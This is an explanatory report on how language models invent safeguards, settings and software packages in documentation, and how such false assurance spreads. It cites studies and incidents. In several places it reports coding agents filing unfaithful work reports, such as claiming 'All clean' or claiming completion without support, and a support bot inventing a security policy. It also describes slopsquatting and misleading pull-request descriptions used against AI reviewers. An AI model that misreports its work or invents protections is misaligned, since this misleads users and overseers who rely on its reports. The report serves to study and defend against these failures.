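# AI-generated documentation that describes nonexistent safeguards, and how it spreads

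## What a nonexistent safeguard is and how it travels

Language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI coding tools, now write much of the text that explains how software works, including installation guides, configuration files, security advice, support emails and summaries of code changes. Some of this text describes safeguards that do not exist. A safeguard is a setting, feature, tool, test or procedure meant to prevent or limit harm to a system, its data or its users. A nonexistent safeguard is one that a document presents as available or in force when it is not. It usually originates as a hallucination, a plausible statement by a language model that is false or has no basis. The harm comes from false assurance, unwarranted confidence that a protection is in place, which leaves people with no apparent reason to add a real one.

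A small case from April 2025 shows most of the pattern. Some users of Cursor, Anysphere's programming editor with a built-in AI assistant, kept getting logged out when they switched machines. One of them wrote to customer support and got an email from "Sam" saying the logouts were intentional because Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature". The technology site eWeek took this wording from a since-deleted Reddit post. Cursor had no such policy. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reported that "Sam" was an AI bot that had made up the rule.

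Users believed it. Some called the change "asinine" on Reddit and Hacker News, some threatened to cancel, and Goldman noted reports that some did. Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, then wrote on Reddit, "We have no such policy." Truell said that customers could use as many machines as they liked and that the answer had come from a front-line support bot. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which reproduces The Register's account, attributes the logouts to a likely race condition, a bug whose outcome depends on the timing of events. It created unwanted sessions on slow connections. Anysphere fixed the bug, began labelling AI-written support emails, and refunded the developer who had raised the matter (eWeek reports refunds for affected users generally).

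The invented rule came with apparent proof, since people really were being logged out and Anysphere had just changed how it secured sessions. It probably lasted so short a time because it was a nuisance, and invented restrictions anger customers within hours. Nobody complains about an invented protection that requires nothing of them, so it could stay in a manual for years.

### Four ways for a safeguard not to exist

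"Nonexistent" covers several different situations, and they call for different checks.

1. The named thing does not exist anywhere. A model writes code that cleans user input with a sanitisation function that no library contains.
2. The thing exists but is absent or switched off here. An application has a check for access keys, and eleven of its older entry points never call it.
3. The thing exists but does something else. A function named "encrypt" only rewrites text in Base64, an encoding that anybody can reverse.
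4. Somebody, or some program, reports a check as done when it was not, or reports a result that the check did not give. A coding agent announces "All clean" on the strength of a line showing only that a checking tool had run.

The sanitisation function comes from Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, a survey of security research on "vibe coding", the practice of describing software in plain language and letting an AI system build it. They list invented functions, parameters, configuration keys and whole security mechanisms among the things models put into code. Their most important point for anyone designing a remedy is that confirming a function exists does not guarantee that it gives the protection its user wants. A lookup can expose an invented name, but not a real function that does the wrong job or a real check that nobody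 connected.

Both occur in running software. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, audited 200 publicly deployed applications that AI agents had written almost entirely, and confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities. They traced 110 of these to security requirements that the agent had applied in only part of the code, as with the eleven unguarded entry points. Another 50 came from work the agent had marked as temporary and never finished. In one application, the sign-in code contains a note to add password verification later and logs users in without it. The Base64 "encryption" was meant to protect the tokens that gave access to users' accounts.

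These are counts of flaws in code, which become nonexistent safeguards in the sense used here only when someone describes the missing protection as present. The note in the sign-in code accurately described what was missing, but a person or a model could still describe that application as having password-protected accounts. Deng and colleagues give one example in which the false assurance was already written down. In a project's instruction file, the coding agent was told to protect a secret key with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each character a place or two along, so that developers could "safely" store the result alongside the code. The agent followed the instruction, and the key was exposed.

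The best evidence of checks that did not happen comes from the reports that agents write when they finish a job. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) draws on real conversations between developers and agents. In the "All clean" case, the agent had run Biome, a tool that checks code for errors and formatting, but had filtered the output to keep only the summary line. That line showed that Biome had checked 236 files, but not that the files were free of errors, and a later run found a formatting error. Of 435 sampled reports, 162 contained at least one false or unsupported claim, though these claims were about all kinds of work, not just safeguards.

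*AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build or improve other agents, found nine final reports that the record did not support, all of which claimed completion. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure conflicted with the record. The numbers are small, but the errors lean towards false reassurance, which is also the risk when documentation describes a nonexistent safeguard.

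### Documentation and its readers

Technical documentation explains what a piece of software does, how to install and configure it, and what it cannot do. *What's wrong with AI-generated docs* (2025), a technical writer's essay from passo.uno, argues that good documentation also covers what a user cannot or should not do, and that these caveats come from support tickets and customer feedback, which a model has usually not seen. The best-known form of documentation is the README, the introductory page of a repository (the shared folder that holds a project's code and its history). *READU* (Baek, Krampf and Pradel, 2026) describes the README as often the first thing a user sees. Tutorials, comments in configuration files and support emails such as Sam's do the same job less formally.

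Documentation is used in different ways. Developers look up a command and copy it. Deployers, the people or organisations that put software into use, read the documentation to decide which settings to turn on and whether the product is safe enough for their purpose. Auditors compare it with a list of requirements. Search tools index and summarise it for people who may never open the original page, and AI agents read it to act on it.

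An agent is a language model that runs commands, edits files or uses other tools to carry out a task. Jha and colleagues set out six levels of how much an agent may do without asking. At the lower levels, the agent only proposes text or edits, and a person accepts them. From level 3, it runs commands and installs software while a person supervises. At level 4, nobody approves individual steps, and a person sees only the outcome.

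Much of what agents install comes as packages, which are named bundles of reusable code that a developer or agent can install with one command. Packages come from registries, public services such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, which supply whatever code somebody has registered under the requested name. PyPI's standing notice to users describes it as "a repository for distributing packages, not a service for auditing them", though newcomers tend to assume that registries vet their contents.

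Agent skills and llms.txt files exist largely for machines to read. An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. An llms.txt is a text file on a website that summarises the site's content for language models and agents. Howard (2024) proposed the format in *The /llms.txt file, v2*, when agents reading documentation was "largely a prediction". The August 2026 revision describes this practice as routine and counts thousands of sites with an llms.txt file.

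The llms.txt file also shows how a person can come to rely on a nonexistent safeguard without anyone lying. Its name resembles robots.txt, the file that sets out what automated visitors may fetch from a site. specification.website's */llms.txt* explains that the resemblance is misleading, because llms.txt is only an index and leaving a page out of it does not protect that page. A site owner who drops a confidential page from the index and considers it hidden is relying on a real file for protection it doesn't provide.

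A pull request is a proposed change to a code project. It includes a written description for the reviewers who decide whether to accept the change. This description is documentation too, and a busy reviewer may read it more closely than the code.

### From a model's sentence to someone's reliance

A false claim of protection can reach the person it harms in five steps. A model writes it, someone publishes it, others copy it, a model or agent reads it, and someone acts or relies on it. Real cases skip steps. In the Cursor case, the bot seems to have written and sent the email in one step, with no employee in between, and users copied the claim by reposting the email.

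When the documentation is written, nothing marks the false sentence as an error, because it is as fluent as the true ones around it. The complaint on passo.uno is that these inventions are plausible and hard to detect. Someone who knows the product could spot one, but people often ask the model because they don't know the product.

Publication is the natural point to check documentation, because a maintainer or editor can compare the text with the software. Some projects publish first and check afterwards. Provide Foundry's *AI Disclosure*, a notice attached to a software project's documentation, states that AI drafted parts of it and that much of it still awaits full human review. It warns that readers may meet "Confident claims about features or behavior that don't actually exist". The notice is unusually candid, but it leaves the checking to readers, who are less able to do it than a maintainer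 or editor.

Human reviewers also miss documentation errors, and did so before language models. Baek and colleagues built a tool that looks for contradictions between a README and the code or outside software it refers to, and ran it on 6,000 recent changes to six popular repositories, including Linux. They reported 66 errors, and the projects had confirmed 44 of them by the time the paper appeared. The errors were of all kinds, and the researchers did not claim that AI wrote them or that they concerned security. But if errors get past Linux's reviewers, they will also get past a lone maintainer working to a deadline.

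People are least likely to check a claim when they copy it. Someone who copies a paragraph into a tutorial or forum answer usually knows less about the product than the original publisher did, and a warning like Provide Foundry's is on a separate page, so it is not copied with the paragraph. After a few copies, a reader who looks for a second source will find several that all come from the same original.

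A model that reads documentation adds little scrutiny unless it also has access to the software and tests the claim. Outdated text does the same harm as text that was never true. The site specification.website warns that a stale llms.txt is worse than none because it "teaches models wrong things".

The last step therefore matters a great deal, and its outcome depends on how the missing thing fails. Some failures are easy to notice. A command to install a package that no registry holds stops with an error, and a call to a missing function normally halts the program when it reaches that line. A user who looks for an invented menu option will also find out fairly soon that it is missing. One user, posting on the social-media server of the software company Panic, described asking WordPress how to change the look of email newsletters. The support bot named two settings. The user searched for them,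 briefly doubted their own sanity, and then heard from a human that no such settings existed.

Other failures produce no error, so the user goes on believing that the protection works. Some programs ignore any setting they do not recognise, so they start as normal even when the configuration file contains an invented security option. There is also no error when someone relies on a document without running anything, as when an auditor reads that a system encrypts its backups and marks that requirement as met.

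Agents remove one of the remaining chances to notice that a safeguard doesn't exist. Jha and colleagues point out that when a tool only makes suggestions, a developer must still choose to install what the model recommends. From level 3, the agent may install it without waiting for a person to decide. The agent then writes a report of what it did. Yang and colleagues observe that developers rarely follow each action and that later agents depend on such records, so one agent's report can become the next agent's documentation.

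### Error, deception and exploitation

All of this can happen without anyone intending harm. The AI Incident Database lists the Cursor case as *Incident 1039*, under false or misleading information, and classes the intent as "unintentional". An automated classifier assigned that label, but it seems right, because Anysphere gained nothing from a rule that drove customers away and withdrew it once people complained.

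Deliberate deception is a different problem, even when the resulting text looks identical. A vendor may advertise encryption that it knows the product lacks. Jha and colleagues describe how a malicious extension, an add-on that gives an agent new tools, could report that an operation succeeded while concealing a destructive one. They also cite a study in which misleading pull request descriptions led AI-assisted security reviewers to approve changes that reintroduced old vulnerabilities. An honest publisher will usually correct a mistake that someone points out, but asking a dishonest one for better documentation is no use, so someone has to catch the deception.

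The main subject here is accidental error, along with the people who exploit it. They don't need to write anything false themselves, because the mistake comes from the model. Kovacs (2026), in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*, reported on researchers who used names that AI assistants invent to run an attacker's code on the user's machine. The attacker only has to claim an invented name before anyone notices that nothing exists under it.

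## Why models describe settings and protections that do not exist

A language model invents a safeguard by the same process that lets it describe a real one. It is trained on many documents to predict how a text continues. If someone asks it for a guide to securing a small file server, it writes what those guides usually contain, such as an encryption setting and a limit on failed logins. Most file servers have these, so most of the guide will be right. But if this server has no login limit, nothing in the process removes the sentence describing one.

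### Plausible names and expected headings

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a statistical reason for this. They compare writing true statements with the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid. Any model that writes can also be used as a judge, by checking whether it gives a statement a high or low probability. A model that judges badly on a subject will therefore also write falsehoods about it. Its error rate in writing is roughly at least twice its error rate when judging an even mix of valid and invalid statements. This bound applies to models that have been through only the first stage of training, and to subjects where wrong answers far outnumber right ones.

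Models have the most trouble judging whether a statement is true when it concerns an arbitrary fact, because such facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues use birthdays as their example. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model can get Einstein's birthday right because many documents repeat it. They don't discuss software settings, but whether a product has a particular option is often the same kind of fact. Thousands of tutorials repeat the options of a popular web server, while those of a small company's backup tool may appear only in its manual.

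Naming conventions make this problem worse because programmers build option names from a small stock of words such as "enable", "max" and "require". A model can combine these words into a well-formed name for almost any option, whether or not the option exists.

In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) asked 17 models to use things that do not exist. One was "-Zsecure-runtime", supposedly a flag that makes the compiler for the Rust programming language build programs with extra protection. Sixteen models treated it as real. The larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models wrote that the flag was unstable and needed the compiler's experimental "nightly" edition, then supplied installation commands and a troubleshooting table. Real flags that begin with "-Z" do need that edition, so the model had applied a real rule to a flag that does not exist. The models did much better with misspelled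 names of real packages, which fooled them only 14% of the time.

Security documents also have expected headings, and models tend to fill them in. *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations* (Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues, 2025) showed how strong this tendency can be. A security advisory is a public notice of a software flaw, and most carry a CVE-ID, a standard identifier made of a year and a number. The researchers collected 100 real identifiers and generated 100 fake ones, which they checked against the US National Vulnerability Database. Between April and June 2024, they gave each identifier to ChatGPT and told it to fill in a template with the title, affected product and version, severity, type of weakness, date and description, and to return nothing else.

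ChatGPT produced a believable advisory for 97 of the fake identifiers and 96 of the real ones. The study calls these advisories "reliable", meaning only that a reader could take them for genuine. For the real identifiers, 95 of the 100 descriptions had nothing to do with the actual flaw. A CVE number is arbitrary and gave ChatGPT little information about the flaw, so ChatGPT filled in the rest from the template. When the researchers asked whether the fake identifiers were real, ChatGPT flagged none as fake. When they gave it the advisories it had written for the real identifiers and asked which identifier each belonged to, it named the original identifier once in 100 attempts.

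The study has limits. One person did all the grading, the template left no room to answer that an identifier did not exist, and the 2024 version of ChatGPT is long out of date. The study is also only indirect evidence about safeguards, since advisories describe dangers, although an advisory that invents the affected versions also implies that all other versions are safe.

The wording of a request matters too. Dasu and colleagues added different phrases to their requests and found the highest rate of invention, 64%, when the request began "For our internal docs". The rate fell to 43% when the user claimed to be learning the language. Each request appeared in only one wording, so differences between the requests may explain part of the gap.

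### Writing without seeing the product

Unlike a person writing a manual, a model that answers from memory can't open the product to check what it does, and its information is only as recent as its training data. Prakash, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained*, reviewed 1,244 answers that GPT, Llama and Gemini models gave to ordinary users' security questions. The answers were good on general knowledge, but they included outdated password advice and overstated what some products protect against. For example, models recommended VPNs, which encrypt internet traffic, as protection against phishing, in which a fake message or site tricks people into giving up their passwords. The researchers tentatively suggest that models pick up such claims from marketing material. If so, a model can describe a nonexistent protection by repeating a seller's exaggeration.

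A model may also fail to use knowledge it has. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created more than 60,000 made-up terms and names from real ones in medicine, science, law and other fields. They asked some models directly whether a term existed, and also asked questions that assumed it did. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted 6% of the made-up terms in a test subset as real when asked whether they existed, but 42% when asked what they meant.

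People who ask for documentation nearly always assume that the feature exists. Someone who asks how to turn on a product's backup encryption, for example, assumes that the product has it. None of Jung and Gonen's terms were software settings, so the percentages may not apply here, but the pattern probably does. They also found that models treated made-up terms much as they treated rare real ones, which suggests that little-known products are especially at risk.

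Jung and Gonen noticed that web search often helped commercial chatbots reject made-up terms, probably because the search found nothing. They warn that search works less well for rare terms that return a few results, and that some workplaces can't allow it for privacy or security reasons. The pages a search finds may also contain the invented setting.

### Why guessing pays

After the first stage of training, developers train a model further to make it more useful and reduce its errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still invent facts after this stage because of how developers score them. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 5% sure of an answer can expect 0.05 points from giving it and 0 from saying "I don't know", so guessing always has the higher expected score. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks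 that the researchers examined score answers this way.

Their remedy is to charge for errors and to state the charge in the question. Suppose that a model should answer only when its confidence is above some threshold t. A right answer still scores 1 and "I don't know" still scores 0, but a wrong answer now costs t/(1 − t) points. If p is the model's chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

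p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t.

At a confidence threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. If a model is 60% sure that a product has an encryption setting, its expected score for describing the setting is 0.6 − (0.4 × 3) = −0.6 points, so "I don't know" is the better response. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − (0.2 × 3) = 0.2, so describing the setting is better. The penalty of 2 that Kalai and colleagues print for this threshold is a slip, since it would make answering worthwhile from 67%. United Nations University's *Why AI Keeps Making Up Facts*, a summary of their argument, gives the correct figure of 3.

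Human ratings push models toward the same behavior as the benchmarks do. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Unless they check whether a protection exists, raters will probably prefer a manual that plainly states how to switch it on to one that says it may not exist.

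The scoring argument is theoretical, but some of Dasu and colleagues' findings fit it well. In 19% of the invented answers, the model warned that the thing might not exist or the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway, as one would expect from a system that gets credit for answering. The models also seem to have room for more caution, since they wrongly refused only one of 1,547 requests they could have met.

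However, several of the models that most often rejected Jung and Gonen's made-up terms were also more reluctant to answer about real ones, so a developer has to decide how many useful answers to give up for each false one avoided. For claims about safeguards, I expect the right threshold for answering to be high, because a reader can still check the product after an "I don't know" but has no reason to after a false "yes".

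### A password rule that nothing enforces

A developer who passes "-Zsecure-runtime" to the Rust compiler gets an error message and no program. An invented line in a configuration file can instead fail without producing an error. *How Good LLM-Generated Password Policies Are?* (Vaidya, Patwardhan and Kundu, 2025) reports a clear example in pwquality.conf, a file that sets password rules on Linux computers.

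The file consists of short lines such as "minlen=8", which requires at least eight characters. PAM, the part of Linux that handles logins and password changes, applies the rules when someone chooses a new password. Vaidya and colleagues gave seven models a series of password policies in plain English and asked for the file matching each one. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini, and versions of Gemini, DeepSeek, Llama 3, Cohere and Bloom. Each model wrote five files per policy from the policy alone, and the researchers then repeated this with a link to the official documentation in the prompt. They compared the results with files they had written by hand.

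The two OpenAI models invented fewer than one setting per file on average, and Cohere's model invented the most. Bloom invented none, but only because it returned blank files. Most models invented more when the policy was a long, wordy standard that contained only two rules the file could enforce. This is probably because many of the standard's requirements have no setting in pwquality.conf, so a model could cover them all only by inventing settings.

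Including a link to the documentation slightly reduced invention by DeepSeek, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 but increased it for Cohere, Gemini and o3-mini. This is weak evidence about whether documentation helps, because the prompt contained only the address, and a model that did not open the page could not use its contents.

One of the invented settings was "check_userpass", which PAM ignored while still enforcing the real settings, such as minlen. Vaidya and colleagues therefore treat a file with a few invented lines as equivalent to the same file without them, and left those lines out when measuring accuracy. The files are equivalent to the computer, but the invented lines may mislead a person who reads them. The name "check_userpass" suggests a check that compares the password with the username, and an administrator has no indication that the line has no effect.

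In this case the harm may be small, because the default rules already reject passwords that contain the username. An invented setting would do more harm if it described a protection that the defaults lack. For example, pwquality.conf can't limit how many times someone may guess a password. A line that supposedly set such a limit would leave the system as open to guessing as before, but someone reading the file could think the problem had been dealt with.

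Mistakes in real settings had different effects. When the researchers gave minlen a word instead of a number, the next password change failed with an error. On the following attempt, PAM ignored the whole file and used its defaults, so a user who tried again could set a password under weaker rules. Cohere's model left out equals signs in three of its five files for one policy, and those files would have enforced none of that policy. Some programs avoid both problems by refusing to start when they find a setting they don't recognise.

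### What newer tests measure

The models in the password study are now old, but Dasu and colleagues tested several from 2026. Their 270 impossible requests named nonexistent packages, compiler flags, programming interfaces and language features, or asked for something mathematically impossible. The models invented something in 54% of their responses and refused in 31%. On 91 similar requests that the models could meet, they invented something only 5% of the time. The 54% figure therefore applies when a user asks for something that doesn't exist, and doesn't measure how often models bring up such things unprompted.

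Larger models were much better at spotting mathematical impossibilities. The smallest models made things up in 84% of these cases, compared with 32% for the largest. For plausible things that don't exist, the rate fell only from 88% to 61%. This may be because textbooks discuss famous impossibilities at length, while hardly anyone writes that a particular compiler flag does not exist.

The closest example to an invented safeguard is "@secure-io/sanitize", a nonexistent package that was supposed to remove harmful code from user-submitted HTML. MiniMax-M3, the model with the lowest rate of invention in the study, attributed the package to Microsoft and documented its options.

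In 47% of the inventions, including this one, the code called something that doesn't exist and would normally fail. Another 43% would have run normally, with the false claim only in a comment, a name or the explanation. Sometimes the model wrote ordinary working code and attached the name of the nonexistent thing to it, which a search for missing packages or functions would not catch. All 17 models have publicly downloadable weights, so the results may not hold for the leading closed models, especially when they can search the web.

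*HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including closed ones such as versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, on advice to ordinary users about privacy, safety and security. Each model answered 450 questions adapted from Reddit posts, five times each. The average score was 82%. The paper says one response in ten scored below 65%, but the share in its detailed results is 14%. That share ranged from 7% for GPT 5.0 to 36% for Qwen 3.

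HelpBench does not count invented features separately, so these scores do not show how often models invent them. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each question that gave points for including correct facts and avoiding particular false or harmful statements. Every scheme also gave points for delivery, such as a professional tone and no unnecessary detail. A low score can therefore mean that an answer was false, incomplete or long-winded. An answer loses points for an invented menu option only if the option conflicts with something in the scheme.

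One of its worked examples involves a protection that didn't exist. A user described destroying sensitive files by moving them into an encrypted vault, deleting the password and then shredding the vault. The user was fairly sure this was completely effective, but moving a file into the vault leaves behind an ordinary deleted copy that recovery software may be able to restore. The model described the method as "thorough" and as adding "defense-in-depth".

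That answer scored 24 points out of 43, or 56%. It earned all 13 points for delivery, including three for putting the most important information first, although that information was wrong. It earned 11 of the 30 points for facts.

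## How often models name software packages that do not exist

Researchers have measured package hallucination, a model's reference to a package that does not exist in the registry, more thoroughly than other kinds of invention in technical text, because package names are much easier to check. A registry either has a package under a given name or doesn't, but nobody keeps a comparable register of every program's security settings. Judging a model's security advice takes an expert, and two experts may disagree.

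These measurements cover invented packages in general. Some would be safeguards if they existed, such as the HTML-cleaning package that MiniMax-M3 attributed to Microsoft, but the large studies don't count those separately.

### From a question to a rate

In the basic experiment, researchers give a model a programming question, extract any package names from its answer, and look up each name in the registry. If the registry has no such package, they count the name as invented.

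Package names can be hard to extract from a model's answers. An answer may contain an installation command such as "pip install requests", which names the package directly. But many answers contain only import statements, which load code that is already installed. In Python, an import statement names a module, which may have a different name from the package that contains it. The package PyYAML, for example, is imported with "import yaml". A researcher who treats every imported name as a package name will count some correct code as hallucination.

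Programming languages come with a standard library, a set of modules that don't need to be installed separately. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a test of mostly small models, reports an average package hallucination rate of 19.3% in one setting. Counting standard-library modules as packages would have raised the rate to 27.4%.

Looking up a package name can miss errors too. Dasu and colleagues describe MiniMax-M2.7 recommending the package "pywfm" for reading oscilloscope files. The pywfm on PyPI is an unrelated machine-learning tool from 2015, so a simple lookup would not catch the error. This may be common with small models. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the names these models invented already existed on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes.

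Researchers report one of two rates. The rate per mention is the share of all package names in the answers that are invented. The rate per generation is the share of answers that contain at least one invented name. For example, if 100 answers contain 80 package names, and four of those names, spread over three answers, are invented, the rate is 5% per mention and 3% per generation. Answers that list many packages count for more in the rate per mention, and answers that name no packages lower the rate per generation.

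### The first large study

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, provides the usual baseline. The researchers tested 16 models and collected 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. About half the questions were popular ones from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Llama 2 wrote the rest from descriptions of widely downloaded packages.

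Because import statements don't reliably show package names, the researchers collected the names in three other ways. They searched for installation commands, which appeared in only 7% of the output. They also gave each code sample back to the model that wrote it and asked which packages it needed, as a user might after a "module not found" error. Finally, they repeated the original question and asked which packages would help with it. They compared every name with January 2024 lists of all packages on PyPI and npm.

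The models named 2.23 million packages, counting repeats, and 440,445 of these (19.7%) did not exist, including 205,474 different invented names. The average rate per mention was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, which anyone can download. The commercial group included only three models, all from OpenAI. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate in the study, at 3.59%, while a small version of DeepSeek had the lowest rate among the open models, at 13.63%.

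Asking for lists of packages may have raised these rates. Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, tested four GPT and Llama models with more than 400,000 prompts. The models invented more packages when a prompt asked them to recommend packages than when it only asked for help with a problem.

To test whether the same names recur, Spracklen and colleagues also took 500 prompts that had each produced an invented name and ran each prompt ten more times. The name returned all ten times in 43% of cases, too consistently to be a random slip, and never returned in 39%. Making the models' word choices more random raised the rate of invention, especially at extreme settings, but restricting the models to likelier words did not lower it.

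Few of the names were near-misspellings. Only 13% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real package name, and nearly half differed from the closest one by six or more. About 9% were real JavaScript packages that the model had offered for Python. Almost none were packages that had once existed and since disappeared. When the researchers asked four models whether particular names were valid, three recognized their own inventions as invalid more than 75% of the time, so these models had often used names that they could have rejected.

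### Slopsquatting

Attackers can exploit package names that models repeatedly invent, a practice called slopsquatting. An attacker asks models ordinary programming questions, collects the invented names and publishes a malicious package under one of them. When a developer later asks a similar question and gets the same name, the installation command that previously failed now installs the malicious package. Installation alone can be enough to run the attacker's code.

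Slopsquatting builds on older attacks. In typosquatting, the attacker registers a misspelling of a popular package's name and waits for someone to type it. In 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan demonstrated dependency confusion, in which a company's computers fetch a public package because it has the same name as one of the company's private packages. Slopsquatting doesn't require a typing mistake or the leaked name of a private package.

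An early assessment of code-writing models rated the risk of malicious package suggestions as low and did not consider invented names, according to Spracklen and colleagues. The researcher Bar Lanyado later published a package under a name that models had invented, and people downloaded it. In Lanyado's tests, GPT-3.5 invented packages at a rate of 24.2%, compared with 5.76% in the larger study, which shows how much the result depends on the questions and the counting method. *Slopsquatting*, Park's paper for the security company Trend Micro, credits the developer Seth Larson with the attack's name, which dates from April 2025 and combines "slop", slang for low-quality AI output, with "typosquatting".

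### The 2026 replication

In April 2026 Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers. The fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, gives these rates:

| Model | Invented names, per mention | Answers with an invented name | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.8% |
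| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.5% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented names per package mention but the lowest per generation, because it so often declined or returned no usable code, which Churilov counts as a refusal. Excluding refusals, about 3.1% of its answers contain an invented name, more than for Claude Haiku 4.5 or DeepSeek V3.2.

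Invented package names typically look ordinary. When asked to set up monitoring for a program, Claude Haiku 4.5 loaded "@opentelemetry/auto", which does not exist, and then a real package from the same family on the next line.

The rates per mention are close to those of OpenAI's models in 2024. The largest change is among open models, where DeepSeek V3.2 now does about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it is the only open model in the test, and small ones can still do far worse. In the 2026 test of mostly small models, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had a rate of 63.1% for Rust packages.

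The best scores from 2024 and 2026, 3.59% and 3.63%, are weak evidence that models have stopped improving, because the two studies collected package names in different ways, each with its own bias. Churilov took names from installation commands and import statements, whereas Spracklen and colleagues got most of theirs by asking the models for lists.

### Real packages counted as invented

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave higher figures of 4.62% to 6.10% per mention and 127 names that all five models invented, and estimated that an outsider could register 53 of those names. The rates had already spread before the correction, and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026) printed them in the listing for an October conference talk. The November version supersedes all of these figures and no longer estimates how many of the names an outsider could register.

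Import names caused the largest error. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Churilov removed 296 of the 1,394 mentions first counted as invented, leaving 1,098. Of those removed, 189 were correct import names of real packages. Another 51 were existing packages missing from the old lists used for checking, and 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a name. Most of the remaining 12 were names whose status was unclear.

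The new version checks the registries directly, using two methods for each and repeating both at least 12 hours later. A name counts as absent only if all four lookups fail to find it. Churilov also compares the date of each existing package with the date of the answer, so a name that somebody registered after the answer still counts as invented.

Some import names are probably still counted as hallucinations, because Churilov recognises them with a public table of about 1,157 common ones, which can miss rarer names. This could affect one of the main findings, that all five models invented more names in Python (4.38% to 5.95% of mentions) than in JavaScript (1.67% to 2.93%), the reverse of the 2024 result. Churilov suggests that Python's less regular naming makes wrong guesses more likely. But JavaScript code normally imports a package under its own name, so any remaining import names inflate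 only the Python rate. They may explain part of the gap, though probably not all of it.

### Names that every model invents

All five models had 104 invented names in common, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These make up under 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names in the study but 42% of all mentions of invented names (2,699 of 6,363). An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. In the 2024 study, by contrast, 81% of the distinct names each came from only one model.

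More than half of the shared names, 54, are one character away from a registered package. Four others are in a part of npm where only the Ember project can register packages. The models may agree on the rest because they learned from the same tutorials and forum posts.

### Whether anyone registers the names

On April 29, 2026, Churilov privately sent the list of shared names to PyPI's security team and to the security company Socket. The next day, the list went into a public repository by mistake and stayed available until November. Churilov used the accident as a natural experiment. If publishing invented names attracts people who want to exploit them, the published names should be registered more often than similar unpublished ones.

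People did not register the published names more often than the unpublished ones. The main comparison was between published names, which all five models had invented, and unpublished names that exactly four of the five had invented, matched for length and frequency. Nobody had registered any of the 87 published names in this comparison, while two of the 101 unpublished names had been registered. Across all 2,282 names, people registered 25 (1.1%) within about six months, including one of the 104 published names.

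This is weak evidence that publication is harmless. With so few names, the experiment could reliably detect only a rise from 1% to about 10.5% or more, so it could have missed a doubling of the rate. Few attackers may have seen the list. Churilov knows of 20 downloads of the archived copy and one public duplicate of the repository.

Researchers and defenders also reserve names, so registration does not prove an attack. One of the 25 packages had contained malware, and npm had removed it. Two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, so the number of malicious packages is unknown.

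The models also suggested at least 23 other names that had once been used for malware. Thirteen of these are now harmless placeholders on npm, and the other ten, on PyPI, no longer exist.

### What the rates mean for a developer

Claude Sonnet 4.6 put an invented name in 2.75% of its answers. If each answer carries that chance independently, the probability of at least one invented name in 100 answers is

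1 − 0.9725^100 ≈ 0.94, or 94%.

The probability of meeting an invented name that someone has registered is much lower. If this applies to 1% of the names, the chance per answer is 0.0275 × 0.01 = 0.000275. Over 100 answers, it comes to

1 − (1 − 0.000275)^100 ≈ 0.027, or about 3%.

The same formula also gives 94% for a company whose developers request 10,000 such answers. *Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that with tens of millions of code completions a day, even a rate of a fraction of a percent would produce tens of thousands of invented packages.

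These estimates are rough because the answers are not really independent. Similar questions tend to produce the same invented name, so the inventions cluster and some developers will see none. The programming language matters even more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented a name in 5.11% of its Python answers and 0.60% of its JavaScript answers, so the chance of seeing at least one invented name in 100 answers is more than 99% for a Python programmer and about 45% for a JavaScript programmer.

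The 1% is also the least certain number in the calculation because it is a share of distinct names, and some names appear far more often than others. An attacker who chose a few common ones could reach many more people than average. But the developer still has to install the package, which may be harmless.

### Errors that a package count leaves out

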